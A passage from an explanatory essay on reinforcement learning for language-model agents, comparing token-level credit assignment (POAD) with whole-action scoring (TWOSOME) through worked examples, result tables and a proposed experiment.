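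The problem returns when the list also contains other kinds of action. Suppose the right action is walking to the kitchen. Walking to the kitchen, the bedroom and the bathroom have 20% each, and actions such as opening the fridge share the other 40%. With raw scores, a small rise in the log-probability of "kitchen" raises the logarithm of the right action's share by 0.8 (1 − 0.2) times as much. For the same rise in "walk", the factor is only 0.4 (1 − 0.6). Training therefore pushes "walk" half as hard as "kitchen", and every push on "walk" also raises the shares of walking to the bedroom and the bathroom, which later experience has to undo.

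#### Credit for each token

POAD, a method from Wen and colleagues, has the critic estimate the expected reward after every token instead of once per action. A token's credit is the change in that estimate. Suppose again that the three walking actions are the only candidates and are equally likely, and that going to the kitchen earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

| Text so far | Expected reward | Credit for the latest token |
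|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | |
| walk | 1/3 | 0 |
| walk to | 1/3 | 0 |
| walk to kitchen | 1 | +2/3 |
| walk to bedroom | 0 | −1/3 |

The token that determines where the agent goes gets all the credit and blame. Wen and colleagues illustrate the same effect with "turn on the TV" and "turn off the TV", where "on" gets the credit, "off" gets the blame, and "turn" and "TV" get neither.

One detail of the calculation matters more than it might seem. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, for example by 5% per step, so that the agent prefers to finish quickly. If the software treats each token as a step, it also discounts within an action. The first token of a ten-token label then receives only 63% of the reward that the last one does, as though later words mattered more. In a text of 128 tokens, the first would receive 0.15%. POAD discounts only between actions. In symbols,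 if *V* is the critic's estimate, *o* the situation and *w₁* to *wⱼ* the tokens so far, training moves the estimate towards

$$V(o, w_{1:j}) \leftarrow \begin{cases} V(o, w_{1:j+1}) & \text{within an action} \\ R + \gamma\,V(o') & \text{after its last token} \end{cases}$$

where *R* is the reward, *γ* the discount and *o′* the next situation. Wen and colleagues prove that the best policy under this rule is also the best policy for whole actions.

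Choosing one token at a time also makes free text more manageable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token texts, but an agent that chooses token by token makes only ten choices, each among 32,000 options.

#### Results with a list and without one

Wen and colleagues tested POAD with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Tan and colleagues' four tasks, which offered about ten possible actions at each step. POAD's final performance was at least as good as TWOSOME's. It also learned faster, and its results varied less across three training runs. A version that discounted rewards within actions did worse than POAD, and the gap widened with stronger discounting.

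POAD may have learned faster partly because it went over each batch of experience five times, while TWOSOME did so only once. This isn't necessarily unfair, because Wen and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method. Tan and colleagues had also found that reusing data made their training unstable, and learning more from the same experience would be an advantage of POAD. But in that case, the faster learning wouldn't come only from giving credit to the right token.

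On six new tasks, such as heating a pizza or doing the laundry, all the trained agents succeeded every time. They differed only in how quickly they finished, which affects the reward.

| New task | Untrained | TWOSOME | Discounting within actions | POAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Hamburger | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Apple pie | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
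| Pizza | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Washing a plate | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Laundry | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

POAD was fastest on five of the six, usually by a small margin. For a robot with a short list of skills, whole-action training seems to be good enough, and better credit assignment mostly saves time.

The more important result is on a task with too many possible actions to list, so TWOSOME can't be used. The agent writes programs of up to 128 tokens that sort data into categories, for instance to predict which patients have a throat infection. A program that runs gets a reward between 0 and 1 for its accuracy, and one that crashes gets −1. POAD learned faster and reached higher scores than the version that discounts within actions. The gap between the two was also wider than in the kitchen and home tasks, as expected for longer actions from Wen and colleagues' analysis.

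They also compared POAD's best program for each of six data sets with the results of CAAFE, a system in which GPT-4 improves a data set for a program that people wrote. POAD's program scored higher on all six, by 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. POAD used a 7-billion-parameter model and two or three hours of training per data set. The comparison favors POAD somewhat, because each program was the best from a run of 10,000 steps, and training rewarded programs for the same kind of score.

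POAD removes one practical argument for scoring. Carta and colleagues could train their agents because a fixed list kept the number of actions small, and so could Tan and colleagues. With POAD, Wen and colleagues show that a model can also learn from rewards while it writes freely, at least when the environment can run whatever it writes and return a numerical reward. A robot's mistakes in a kitchen can do more harm than a program that crashes, so the designer would still need software to stop bad actions during training.

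### What newer agents do

Many newer agents, including some in *MetaAct*, generate an action and have software check whether it is allowed. POAD's competitors first adopted scoring mainly because small models often wrote invalid actions. Tan and colleagues thought that most models, especially those below 65 billion parameters, couldn't follow a restriction in the prompt exactly.

Avoiding malformed actions is now a weaker reason to prefer scoring. VirtualHome couldn't run most of GPT-3's plans, but *Agent Behavior Maps* found that the newer models it checked gave malformed actions very little probability. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but malformed actions now seem to be a small part of the problem.

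Agents that generate actions still often produce well-formed ones at the wrong moment, as the rule-breaking in *MetaAct*'s simulated laboratory showed. Scoring the same actions wouldn't fix this by itself, since a scoring agent can also rank a badly timed action first. Both kinds of agent need something like an affordance or a check that the action suits the moment.

No published experiment seems to compare scoring with generating on a current model while keeping the tasks, the list of actions and the checks the same. PaLM and GPT-3 date from 2022 or earlier, and GPT-4o, the newest model in the comparisons above, came out in 2024. A useful test would run one open-weight model, whose log-probabilities are available, in four ways: scoring alone, scoring with affordances, generating alone, and generating with the same affordances as a check on each action. The prompt should show the list in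 every version, because otherwise the generating agent has to guess which actions are allowed. The test would need several hundred tasks to detect a difference as small as the one between scoring and generating in SayCan's kitchen.
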